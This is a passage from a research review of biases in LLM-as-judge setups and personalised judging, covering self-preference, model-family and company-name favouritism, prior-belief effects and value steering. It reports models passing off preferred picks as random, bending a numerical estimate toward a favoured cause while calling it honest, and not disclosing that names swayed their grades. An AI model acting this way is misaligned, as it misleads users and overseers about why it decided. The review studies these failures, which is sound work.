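If a judge favours its own answers because it recognises them, disguising them should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng asked each judge, in a separate conversation, which of two answers it had written. When the judge's own answer was wrong, recognising it correlated with preferring it, at 0.63. This correlation alone does not show that recognition causes the preference, because a judge may guess that it wrote whichever answer it agrees with.

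The researchers then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms chosen by another model. Judges recognised these answers as their own less often and voted less often for their own wrong answers. The synonyms might have had this effect by making the answers worse, so the researchers also showed the altered answers to judges that had not written them. Those judges' preferences changed much less, and people who read 500 examples rated the two versions as equal in quality. Small changes of style also helped in a programming test, where the rewritten code still passed the same checks.

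A more thorough disguise of authorship, in which each judge paraphrased its competitor's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style, increased both self-recognition and self-preference. Because style no longer distinguished the answers, the judges apparently relied on which one they agreed with.

Style still affected the verdicts. In a further test, the researchers swapped the reasoning attached to the judge's option and the competitor's option. The three stronger models were more likely to choose the competitor's correct option when it came with their own reasoning. A judge's preference for familiar wording can therefore conflict with its preference for answers it agrees with.

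Mahbub and Feng point out that removing self-preference entirely would mean separating a judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct. That would be a strange aim for a reading test, where the judge needs to understand the passage to mark the answers. But judging for Ines requires some separation of this kind. The judge should use its knowledge of running injuries but set aside its own view of how long a good answer should be, and changing a few words in the answers cannot achieve that.

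### Favouring answers from the same family

A judge can also favour answers from other models in its family, meaning the same developer's series. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this with four families of openly available models. One judge from each family compared the answers that every pair of families gave to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own answers. An answer's support was 1 if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both, and usually 0.5 if the result changed with the order.

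To test whether judges favor their own model family, the researchers compared how much support different judges gave to the same family's answers. For example, they checked whether Qwen answers received more support from the Qwen judge than from the other three judges. They did not compare the support one judge gave to different families, because even a fair Qwen judge would support Qwen answers more if Qwen models wrote the best ones.

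| Family of the answers | Support from the same-family judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference between judges | Result of the obvious test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |

The Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families equally, but the obvious test makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look fair because Qwen's answers were generally strong and Yi's generally weak. Judges from all four families showed a statistically significant preference for their own family's answers. The preference persisted after the researchers accounted for which answer two human annotators had agreed was better. On those items, coming from the judge's family added about 0.38 to an answer's log-odds of winning, which would raise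 a 50% chance to about 59%.

Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. The judges gave each token, or piece of a word, in those answers roughly twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the preference by 61%, but did not eliminate it. Awuni and colleagues do not treat the reduction as proof that familiarity causes the preference.

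Changing the make-up of the judging panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel that balanced the model families. A mixed panel can offset one family's advantage over another.

### Telling the judge who wrote an answer

Judges also respond to a statement about who produced an answer, even when the statement is false. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this without any model-written text, so that style could not reveal the author. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients, such as events or characters, from the same list of 200 sentences. The selections were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The same ten models then rated all the selections on a seven-point scale.

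Without labels, some judges rated their own selections higher than other selections, by 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 and 0.86 for GPT-5.5. Other judges also liked Kimi's selections, which suggests that those selections were good. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average advantage was 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18. This control, too, removes tastes that all the judges share.

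The researchers next paired selections that a judge had rated about equally, one its own and one from another model. They showed the judge each selection under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". Under the first label, the judges gave their own selections an average of 4.92 and other models' selections 4.91. Under the second, the averages were 4.50 and 4.48. Changing the label shifted scores by about 0.4 points, while the true author made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with the judges' earlier scores without labels, the "own" label raised ratings and the "other" label lowered them.

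An author's name, unlike a shared opinion, is easy to remove from a judging prompt, so prompts should leave it out unless the task depends on it.

### Tastes and beliefs

Models also have preferences unrelated to their own text or that of related models. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to choose between numbers, baby names or invented city names, where no answer was right. All five favoured larger numbers, choosing them 70% to 79% of the time, and names popular among babies born in 2020. Each pair appeared in both orders under 50 differently worded questions. The wording strengthened or weakened some preferences, often for no obvious reason. A judge's preferences under one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to its preferences under another.

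A model's preference for certain numbers rarely does harm, but its beliefs about a subject can distort its judgment of something else, such as how well someone argued. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ConvinceQA, a collection of 27,756 persuasive arguments. They asked models to rate the persuasiveness of arguments on different sides of matters of opinion, harmful claims and misinformation. Models rated a bare assertion that agreed with their trained beliefs above a well-made argument against those beliefs, even when instructed to consider only rhetoric.

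Zahraei and colleagues found three kinds of failure. In the most common, which made up 88% of the failures they analysed, the judge gave a higher rating because it agreed with the claim. According to the project's website, the models noticed in these cases that the argument was weak and inflated the score anyway. A fuller rubric might not help such a judge, because the judge had already found the fault that the rubric would describe.

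The bias also appeared in essay scoring and debate judging, where a grader should reward a good case for a view it rejects. Fine-tuning a model on a fictional character reproduced the bias, which is evidence that training can create it. The researchers trace most of its growth to direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that such training can exaggerate whichever group's opinions are more common in the data.

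### Choosing at random for someone else

When a judge is asked to choose at random, its preferences should not affect the choice. In the leisure test mentioned earlier, Betley and colleagues first had models rate 100 activities in Los Angeles from 0 to 100, averaging 20 ratings for each. In new conversations, a user then described a group of friends who could not agree between two of the activities. The prompt asked the model to pick one completely at random and not to factor in any preferences. The test included 10,000 such pairings.

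The researchers ran the test under three conditions: with no tools, with a clock that gave the time to a millionth of a second, and with a simulated fair coin. The table gives the correlation between a model's rating of an activity and how often the model picked it. A correlation of 0 means the ratings did not predict the picks, and 1 means they predicted them perfectly. The correlation does not measure how far a favourite beat its rivals.

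| Model and reasoning setting | No tools | Clock | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra high | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

The clock's digits would have been random enough if the models had first chosen a rule for interpreting them. GPT-5.5 checked the clock every time but often chose the rule only afterwards. Opus 4.7 did the same when choosing between climbing Mount Baldy, which it had rated 73, and bottle service at a nightclub, which it had rated 20.5. In one run, it took an even number to mean the mountain. In another, where that rule would have sent the friends to the nightclub, it used a different rule and chose the mountain again. A coin flip is harder to reinterpret this way, because heads usually means the first option.

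Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their maximum reasoning setting, even without tools. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the bias fell as the reasoning setting rose. The models may have been trying to choose randomly and needed enough reasoning to correct themselves. But failed attempts at fairness cannot fully explain the bias, because the models' visible answers mostly presented the choice as random, sometimes after their reasoning had openly settled on a favourite.

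Betley and colleagues also considered whether the models were picking what they thought was good for the user. They collected separate ratings of how much each activity would benefit the user, then checked how well the models' own preferences and the benefit ratings each predicted the picks, controlling for the other. For GPT-5.5 with the clock, the model's own preferences predicted the picks (0.35) but the benefit ratings did not (−0.01). For GPT-5.5 without tools, both did (0.49 for preferences and 0.40 for benefit). For Opus 4.8 without tools, benefit was the better predictor (0.35, against 0.14 for preferences). The two sets of ratings were so similar that the researchers could not rule out that the models were choosing for the user's benefit.

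Even if these picks came from concern for the user, they would not be random. A judge that chose the long training plan because the section on injuries would be good for Ines could still be wrong about which plan she would prefer, since people often choose something other than what an adviser thinks they need.

### Grading answers that carry a company's name

The second experiment is closer to ordinary judging. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents (models that can open files and run programs) spreadsheets, each with ten questions and four answers per question. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the spreadsheets attributed them at random to Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. An agent that ignored the names would choose each name 25% of the time. The agents Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.4) each graded 2,500 questions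 from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests, and 2,500 mathematical proofs.

Both agents favoured answers attributed to a more capable model, and they also tended to favour answers attributed to their own company's models. On the proofs, Claude Code chose answers attributed to Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those attributed to GPT-4o in 26%. Codex preferred GPT-4o to Claude Opus 3 on the everyday requests, but had no preference between them on the proofs.

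An agent might favour a name because it expects better answers from that model, not out of loyalty to a company. To test this, the researchers asked the underlying models how well they expected each named model to perform. On everyday requests, Opus 4.7 rated Claude Opus 3 below GPT-4o but chose the answers attributed to Claude Opus 3 more often. GPT-5.4 rated Claude Opus 3 slightly above GPT-4o but chose the answers attributed to GPT-4o more often. These mismatches count against expected quality as the explanation. On the proofs, however, Opus 4.7's ratings agreed with its choices, so expected quality could explain the 37%. A third agent, based on Qwen, favoured the Anthropic names although none of the answers carried its own company's name, so an agent can prefer a name without any tie to the company behind it.

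The evidence of company loyalty is stronger for Claude, because it also appeared in other tests. In one, a user choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid one asked for research papers to help them decide. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on making dull jobs more interesting in 50% of its answers when Anthropic was making the offer, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. A judge that explains its verdict could similarly support the answer it favours with reasons that are each true.

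GPT models showed no preference for OpenAI in the job test or in questions about the future of AI, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. These models may have resisted a preference or, as in Tomas's case, may have had none to resist. Betley and colleagues developed most of the tests on Claude models, which may make Claude look worse.

### Whether telling a judge to be impartial works

In the spreadsheet test, telling the agents to load only the columns appropriate for a fair assessment eliminated Claude Code's bias but not Codex's. Both agents became unbiased when the instructions specified the question and answer columns. Under those instructions, the agents didn't choose which columns to load and didn't see the names.

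In another of Betley and colleagues' tests, models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's median estimate without the bet, and the good side varied, so an unbiased model would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. Adding "Don't give a biased answer" to the prompt reduced the bias of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 but had little effect on Opus 4.7.

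Longer instructions reduced the bias more. The system prompt Anthropic uses in its chat product cut it by more than half for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, as did a prompt that stressed transparency and opposition to deception. Tests that use a model without a system prompt may therefore overstate the problem in some finished products. The reduction depends on the model and the prompt, so a developer would have to measure it for each judge.

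Telling a judge to ignore its preferences failed in most of the random-choice tests, and telling it to judge rhetoric alone failed in ConvinceQA. The most reliable fix was to remove the judge's means of acting on a preference, by hiding the names or supplying a coin. This is harder when the model judges for Ines. A developer can remove an author's name from the prompt, but the judge has to read the answers, and its own taste responds to their length and detail.

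A judge's explanation is a poor check on whether the instruction worked. When the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million giraffe spots, Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its figure down to 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest. In the spreadsheet test, none of the 1,500 transcripts the researchers checked mentioned that the names might have affected the grades. None of the prompts added in the giraffe test made Claude's reasoning consistently more open about the remaining bias. Betley and colleagues suggest that models trained to put some values above a user's instructions, for instance by refusing harmful requests, may also do so in cases where they should not. They note that this would not explain why the models fail to disclose the bias. A better check, already described for profiles, is to change only the name, the side or the stakes and see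 whether the verdict changes.

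## Applying stated values that conflict with the model's own

When a prompt states what someone values, missing information no longer explains a model's wrong verdict about them. The main remaining explanations are that the model failed to use the stated values or that its own preferences influenced the verdict. Shortening the person's profile may help if the model overlooked a stated value, but not if its own preferences overrode that value.

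### A test with 288 simulated users

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds its users from the World Values Survey, which has asked some 94,000 people about religion, politics, family and work. Ten of the survey's questions place a respondent on two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put quality of life first.

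The researchers picked 18 respondents with different combinations of views and turned each one's answers into about 200 plain statements, such as "God is not important in my life". They created 288 users by combining each of these value profiles with each of 16 style profiles, which record whether the user likes answers that are long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold.

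The 24 questions, such as "Should I believe in God?", came from the PRISM conversations, and each matched a survey item. GPT-4o wrote two answers to each question that leaned towards opposite sides of the item, and the researchers produced versions in contrasting styles. Each combination of user, question and style feature had six pairs of answers. In four pairs the answers differed in values, with matching or differing styles, and in the other two they differed only in style. With 288 users, 24 questions and 4 style features, this made 165,888 pairs.

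Four LLM judges (GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and two Skywork reward models chose between the answers. All six are small or fast models that newer ones have since overtaken. There were eleven prompt settings. One had no profile, and five had a profile: values only, style only, both with values first, both with style first, and both with no stated priority. The other five repeated the profile settings with step-by-step reasoning.

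### Finding the relevant lines

The best judge's accuracy rose from 42% without a profile to about 75% with the full profile. The two reward models reached at most about 63%. The 42% is odd because the test is meant to be balanced, so a judge without a profile should be right about half the time. The judges' default tastes may have happened to clash with more of the simulated users' preferences than they matched.

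Values alone or style alone added about 12 points on average. Neither could have brought a judge to 100%, because a third of the pairs differed only in style, and a list of values gives a judge no basis for choosing between such answers.

Ghate and colleagues contrast the 75% with an accuracy above 99% when the prompt contains only the relevant value and style statements. But they had kept only the conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose correctly every time from those statements alone. Its score would therefore be near-perfect even if it had failed on many of the conversations they discarded. This makes the 25-point gap an unreliable measure of how much a judge's accuracy falls when the relevant statements are part of a long profile.

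The filter shows that the answers carry the intended values and styles, so vague answers are unlikely to explain the errors. It doesn't show how much a long profile hurts the performance of any particular judge. GPT-4.1 is a stronger model than GPT-4.1-mini, and none of the eleven settings gave the six tested models only the relevant statements, so some of the 25 points may reflect weaker judges rather than longer profiles. A cleaner comparison would test each judge with the full profile and with only the relevant statements, on pairs chosen without regard to how any model did on them.

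The effect of step-by-step reasoning is better evidence that judges overlook lines in the profile. When the profile included values, reasoning raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 5 to 6 points and Qwen's by 2 to 4. The gains were smaller when the profile covered only style, in four statements. Neither Llama nor Gemini improved, though the researchers had switched off Gemini's built-in reasoning and capped its output length.

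Two of the published examples show why even these gains are hard to interpret. In one, the user's profile included the line about God not being important. GPT-4.1-mini chose the answer that favoured faith, but after reasoning it quoted the line and chose the other answer. The original mistake could have come from overlooking the line or from a preference for formal writing, since the answer favouring faith was also the more formal one and the judges tended to like formal answers.

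In the other example, the user thinks abortion is wrong. The model lists more than a dozen of the user's beliefs, including ones about working mothers and government surveillance, and infers the right choice from the user's generally conservative outlook. It never mentions the user's answer about abortion, although the full profile includes every available answer. The same reasoning could have produced the wrong verdict for a conservative user with a liberal view of abortion.

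### The judges' default values and styles

When given no profile, all six models favoured answers that gave little importance to God, national pride and respect for authority, and that put quality of life above security. They differed on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. Overall, they leaned strongly towards secular values and moderately towards self-expression. They also tended to prefer answers that were long, formal and hard to read, except that Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly preferred concise ones.

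Some of these leanings may predate any training on human preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. Each reward model scored every word in its vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships. One developer had trained a model from each family on the same preference data, and the Gemma-based model scored "Love" highest while the Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest.

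The researchers found the same difference in the language models before they were turned into reward models. It also persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. A developer who collects preference labels from a group of users may therefore get a reward model that partly reflects the values of the language model it was built from. But one-word replies are very unlike ordinary answers, and the study doesn't show how often the difference would change a choice between two full answers.

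In the EVALUESTEER results, the judges were 1 to 2 points more accurate for users with secular values. If the judges' own values were the main source of error, the gap would probably be much larger, like the 38 points between Tomas and Ines for the judge that gave both preferences equal weight.

However, the average understates the effect. Only ten of the 24 questions concern the survey items that define the two axes, and the answers differ in values in only two thirds of the pairs. If the whole advantage came from those items, it would be roughly 4 to 7 points on the relevant pairs. A user classed as secular may also hold a traditional view on a particular item. A sharper test would sort the pairs by whether the judge's choice without a profile was already right for the user, then compare the judge's accuracy with the profile between the two groups. This would also capture the influence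 of the judges' own style preferences. That influence cancels out in the comparison of secular and traditional users because every value profile appears with all 16 style profiles.

On this evidence, the judges' own values explain a small part of the errors. Failure to find or apply the relevant lines probably explains more, but the published averages do not separate its effect from that of the judges' tastes in style.

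### When style and values conflict

In some pairs, one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style. When the prompt did not prioritise either, all six models chose the style match more often, by 33 percentage points on average and by 47 for one of the reward models. The 200 value statements might have made the relevant ones hard to pick out, so Ghate and colleagues repeated the test with four statements of each kind, including at least one relevant value. The models still favoured style.

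The models may give more weight to style, or style may be easier to detect. The long answers averaged 218 words and the short ones 49, while an answer that counted as conflicting with the user's values was sometimes only more neutral than the alternative. The smaller judges and the reward models also followed style better than values when the prompt stated which should come first, which suggests that ease of detection plays a part.

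Choosing the style match is not clearly a mistake here, because nothing in the profile establishes whether style or values matter more to the user. The benchmark still counts the value match as correct when the prompt states no priority. Style and values conflict in one of the six kinds of pair, so a judge that always followed style on those pairs would lose about 17 points when no priority is stated, without contradicting anything in the prompt.

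When the stated values do not settle a comparison, judges often pick a winner anyway without saying so. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, gave judges a list showing which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. The judges were to name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and otherwise to report that the criteria did not settle the matter. Six open models with reasoning off or unavailable handled every clear case correctly, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted. Every such choice that stayed the same when the answers were swapped favored the answer that won on more criteria, although the prompt had expressly forbidden deciding that way.

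With reasoning enabled, three models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning cannot supply a priority that nobody has stated. When GPT-6.1-sol judged ordinary text with no rule for trade-offs, it failed to state the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. Including the user's priorities in the prompt, or letting the judge leave a conflict undecided, would avoid much of this guesswork.

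A judge can find the right criteria and still weight them in its own way. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 judges compared pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Among the 19 judges without severe position bias, when two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to come from how they weighted the attributes. Agreement was lower on some important attributes, including factual accuracy (64.2%).

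The researchers then kept each judge's attribute comparisons fixed and used a set of reference labels to learn new weights. Agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0% on average, and all 21 judges improved. Naming the six most important attributes in the prompt gave less control. For Qwen3.5-4B, it raised accuracy but moved the judge's estimated weights further from the target weights. The labels came from public datasets, not individual users, but the result suggests a limit to written profiles. For example, "prefers short answers" describes what Ines cares about, but not how much detail she would give up for brevity.

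Other judges fail even without a long profile to search or weigh. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of a grading criterion for 1,000 health conversations and left the answers unchanged. The judge should have reversed its verdict each time, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for answers written by Llama. It may have paid too little attention to the criterion or kept to its own view of a good medical answer. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

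### High-stakes dilemmas from another person's perspective

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *CLASH*, tested whether models can apply someone else's values to a serious decision. They collected 345 dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and government, such as a doctor's choice of which patient should receive a kidney when one of them is a close friend. For each dilemma, they used GPT-4o to help write 11 descriptions of a "Character A", 3,795 in all, which varied the character's view of a proposed action. The model had to decide whether the character would find the action acceptable, answering yes, no or ambiguous.

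Some of the characters described care about the values on both sides but put one first, so the right answer is yes or no. Others give both sides equal weight, so the right answer is "ambiguous". Another group used to favour one side but now gives both equal weight. Three students who did not know the intended answers agreed with one another almost perfectly, and two other people scored 92.8% on a sample of 50 dilemmas. The table gives the accuracy of five of the 14 models.

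| Model | Puts one side first | Torn equally | Has become equally torn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.4% | 24.1% | 59.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.2% | 51.0% | 51.3% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 97.0% | 12.5% | 37.4% |
| Mistral 123B | 85.2% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.3% | 26.4% | 24.6% |

In CLASH, the strongest models nearly always followed a character's stated priority, even though the character also cared about the other side. Their accuracy was far above the 75% in EVALUESTEER, though the comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ. A CLASH description is short and concerns the decision at hand, whereas most of the 200 statements in an EVALUESTEER profile are irrelevant to any one question. The difference in accuracy therefore fits the view that models have more trouble finding relevant values than accepting them.

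The models did much worse when the character had no priority. They tended to give a definite answer, like the judges that named a winner when the criteria conflicted. Some wrote that the character "might" accept the action and then answered no. In failed attempts, the models more often settled on one side early and stuck to it.

Lee and colleagues also report that models were on average 43 points less accurate about the current views of characters who had become torn than about the same characters' previous views. They interpret this as difficulty following a change of values. But the correct answer also changed from yes or no to "ambiguous", which the models were already reluctant to give. When a character met a challenge to their values and kept them, GPT-5 was only 4 points less accurate about the current view than about the previous one.

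To measure the pull of a model's own preferences, the researchers grouped the dilemmas by the values in conflict, such as safety and self-esteem. They placed each model's choices on a scale from 0, always choosing safety, to 1, always choosing self-esteem. Steerability towards a value is then

steerability = distance moved towards the value / distance available.

Suppose a model scores 0.3 without a character description, so it leans towards safety. A character who puts self-esteem first raises the score to 0.72, a change of 0.42 out of a possible 0.70, which gives a steerability of 0.6. A character who puts safety first lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.06, a change of 0.24 out of a possible 0.30. That gives a steerability of 0.8, so this model is easier to steer in the direction it already leans.

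Across models and pairs of values, the more strongly a model preferred one value, the harder it tended to be to steer towards the opposing one (rank correlation −0.243). The relationship was stronger in the Qwen models (−0.629) and the Llama models (−0.547), but it was not statistically significant for Mistral, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5. Larger models were easier to steer overall, while smaller models were more likely to steer more easily in one direction than in the other.

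Models were also more accurate when the prompt asked about the character as a third party than when it put them in the character's place. Third-person framing made them more steerable for most pairs of values. One exception was steering towards safety and away from self-esteem, where first-person framing worked better, perhaps because developers train models to emphasise safety. These results suggest asking the model which answer Ines would prefer rather than telling it to be Ines, although choosing between two answers is a different task from deciding whether an action is acceptable.

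A developer with access to a model's word probabilities can also counteract its defaults directly. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, ran five open models with two prompts at once, one containing a persona and the other a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then scored each possible next word as

score = persona score + α × (persona score − default score).

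When α is zero, the model follows the persona prompt as usual, and a larger α pushes it further from its default behaviour. On a benchmark where models answer questions about personality, politics and ethics, raising α from 0 to 2 increased Qwen 2.5 7B's steerability from 0.60 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simply giving the model five persona statements instead of one raised it to 0.85. More text helps when all of it points towards the intended answer, which most of a 200-line profile does not. Strong amplification made some models worse at following formatting instructions and at mathematics.

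### People with unusual combinations of traits

Models may also replace a person's stated view with the one they associate with that person's group. Liu, Diab and Fried studied this in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024), using "incongruous personas", in which one trait makes another less likely, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. They asked seven models to write, rather than judge, statements that the persona would agree with, and GPT-4 decided which side of the issue each statement supported.

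The models were 9.7 percentage points less likely to support the stated view when the persona was incongruous, meaning that its view was atypical of its group. The gap was widest for politics, where the success rate fell from 92.5% to 75.9%, and narrowest for gender, where it fell from 82.8% to 78.1%. When the models failed, they sometimes wrote the group's typical view, although the prompt had stated the opposite. The models' own answers to the same survey questions explained less than 2% of the variation in steerability, so stereotypes about the group are a more likely explanation than the models' own opinions.

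Those models are now old, and studies of newer ones have tested related tasks. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to represent such personas. Average accuracy in predicting survey answers rose from about 28% to between 38% and 41%. But the paper's main comparison of typical and unusual personas covers the wording and variety of the models' writing, not their accuracy.

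*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) offers evidence that stereotypes can still override supplied text. GPT-5.1 and a Gemini model played Democrats and Republicans who had read briefing material. On questions about the opposing party, GPT-5.1's opinions moved in the opposite direction from real people's. On questions about the persona's own party, they moved in the right direction but too far. Gemini's opinions came close to the human result on the opposing party but moved the wrong way on the persona's own party. The researchers attribute both patterns to partisan stereotypes that outweighed the briefing.

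*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, made unsupported inferences at a rate of 44.8% for users who fitted stereotypes and 37.0% for users who defied them. All 12 had a higher rate for users who fitted stereotypes. A profile that defies a stereotype may make a model more cautious about filling in details. But the study counted unsupported inferences about users, and a judge can choose the wrong answer without making any.

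The EVALUESTEER data allow a rough check of whether judges are less accurate for people with unusual combinations of values. Of the four combinations in the survey, traditional values with self-expression values are the rarest, at 12.8% of respondents, and traditional values with survival values are the most common, at 41%. When the prompt included both the user's values and style preferences, the Qwen-based Skywork reward model's accuracy was less than half a percentage point lower for the rarest combination than for the most common. This is a weak test, because the model was right only about 62% of the time for either group and the combinations are much broader than a liberal's view of military spending. A direct test would give current judges two profiles that state the same view, one from a person whose group usually holds it and one from a person whose group usually does not, and compare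 the verdicts on the same pair of answers.

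## Predicting what a particular person prefers

EVALUESTEER gave each judge a list of what its simulated user valued. Real profiles seldom contain the preference that decides a comparison, so judges that rely on them may also err because they lack information.

In 2024, Dong and colleagues asked whether language models could infer people's preferences from profiles of them. Researchers were already using LLM judges to score personalized assistants, but few had compared the judges' scores with the choices of the people the assistants were meant for.

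### Testing judges against people's own answers

The study used four datasets in which people had described themselves and had also made a choice or written something. The judge read a person's profile and two options, and had to pick the one that person had chosen or written. On PRISM, the profile held nine demographic facts, such as age, education and religion, and the options were two chatbot answers that the person had rated. On OpinionQA, which draws on Pew Research Center surveys, the judge predicted people's answers to 15 two-option questions. In the other two datasets, the judge had to identify which of two texts the person had written. The texts were essays about a news article in Empathetic Conversation, and posts full of clues about their writers in Personal Reddit.

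GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four judges. It was right 94.6% of the time on Personal Reddit, 72.8% on PRISM, 63.5% on OpinionQA and 59.1% on Empathetic Conversation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4's average of 72.5% is inflated by Personal Reddit, where a profile often obviously matches one of the texts, as "enjoys outdoor activities" matches "I love hiking". Without Personal Reddit, the average is 65%.

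Dong and colleagues blamed persona sparsity, the shortage of relevant facts in a profile. To test this, they cut the profile down to the person's religion, which they considered one of the less useful facts. The table combines their counts for GPT-4. A verdict counts as confident if the judge's rating of its own certainty, on a scale from 1 to 100, passed a threshold of 80.

| Test and profile | Right overall | Confident verdicts | Right when confident |
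|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, full profile | 72.7% | 120 of 991 | 90% |
| PRISM, religion only | 72.7% | 92 of 995 | 88% |
| OpinionQA, full profile | 63.4% | 480 of 3,015 | 80% |
| OpinionQA, religion only | 58.8% | 10 of 3,015 | 40% |

Adding the rest of the profile to religion raised accuracy by about five points on OpinionQA but did not help GPT-4 on PRISM. This casts further doubt on the four-point gain mentioned earlier, since religion alone is unlikely to account for it. The full profile did help Command R+, whose accuracy rose from 67% with religion only to 72%. However, Dong and colleagues note that one answer on PRISM was often so much better than the other that the choice was obvious regardless of who was choosing.

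### What the judge's confidence tracked

The prompt included an instruction to base certainty on how strongly the profile supported the choice. GPT-4 seems to have followed it on OpinionQA, because its confident verdicts almost disappeared when the profile shrank. On PRISM, its confident verdicts fell only from 120 to 92 and stayed nearly as accurate, so its confidence there probably depended more on the gap in quality between the answers than on information about the person.

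The threshold also left most cases undecided. On PRISM it excluded 88% of the comparisons, though GPT-4 had judged about 70% of those correctly. On Empathetic Conversation only four of 506 verdicts passed. A developer who kept only the confident verdicts would get a more accurate set, but it would probably consist largely of comparisons on which most readers agree. Such a filter tends to remove cases like Ines's preference for the shorter plan.

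A confidence threshold of 80 was not comparable across judges. GPT-3.5 passed it on 97% of OpinionQA questions and was right on 57% of those, no better than on the questions where it fell short. Command R+ passed it on two of 3,015 questions. On PRISM, Command R+ gave 149 confident verdicts when given a person's full profile and 214 when given only their religion.

### Outside humans with the same profile

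If the profiles lack the necessary facts, people who read them should struggle too. Dong and colleagues gave 300 of the OpinionQA cases to 30 American annotators, with three annotators judging each case. The majority vote was right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time. With 300 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about five and a half points, so the study found no difference between them. Individual annotators were right 59.6% of the time, and any two of them agreed on about 60% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

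GPT-4 appeared to do better than the human majority when confident, at 79% against 71%. Those figures come from 48 and 42 cases, too few to establish an advantage.

The similar scores are consistent with the idea that the profile limits how accurate predictions can be. They do not prove it, because a model and an annotator may share stereotypes, such as those about older churchgoers, and so make the same mistakes. The result shows that hiring outsiders would not have solved the problem.

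Dong and colleagues recommended collecting more first-person labels and suggested using confident LLM judges where none exist. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) also uses a model in place of people, with gpt-6-luna making the choices that the benchmark attributes to its personas. The measurements have a correlation of 0.99 between two halves of the prompts, and swapping the answers' labels changes little. This consistency does not show that a real person matching the persona would choose the same way.

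### How far individuals depart from the average

Predicting individual preferences matters only if people differ enough that a pooled judgment misrepresents what they prefer. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) looked for such differences on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote. They ranked the models separately for each of the 115 users with at least 25 votes, then compared each ranking with the one based on everyone's votes.

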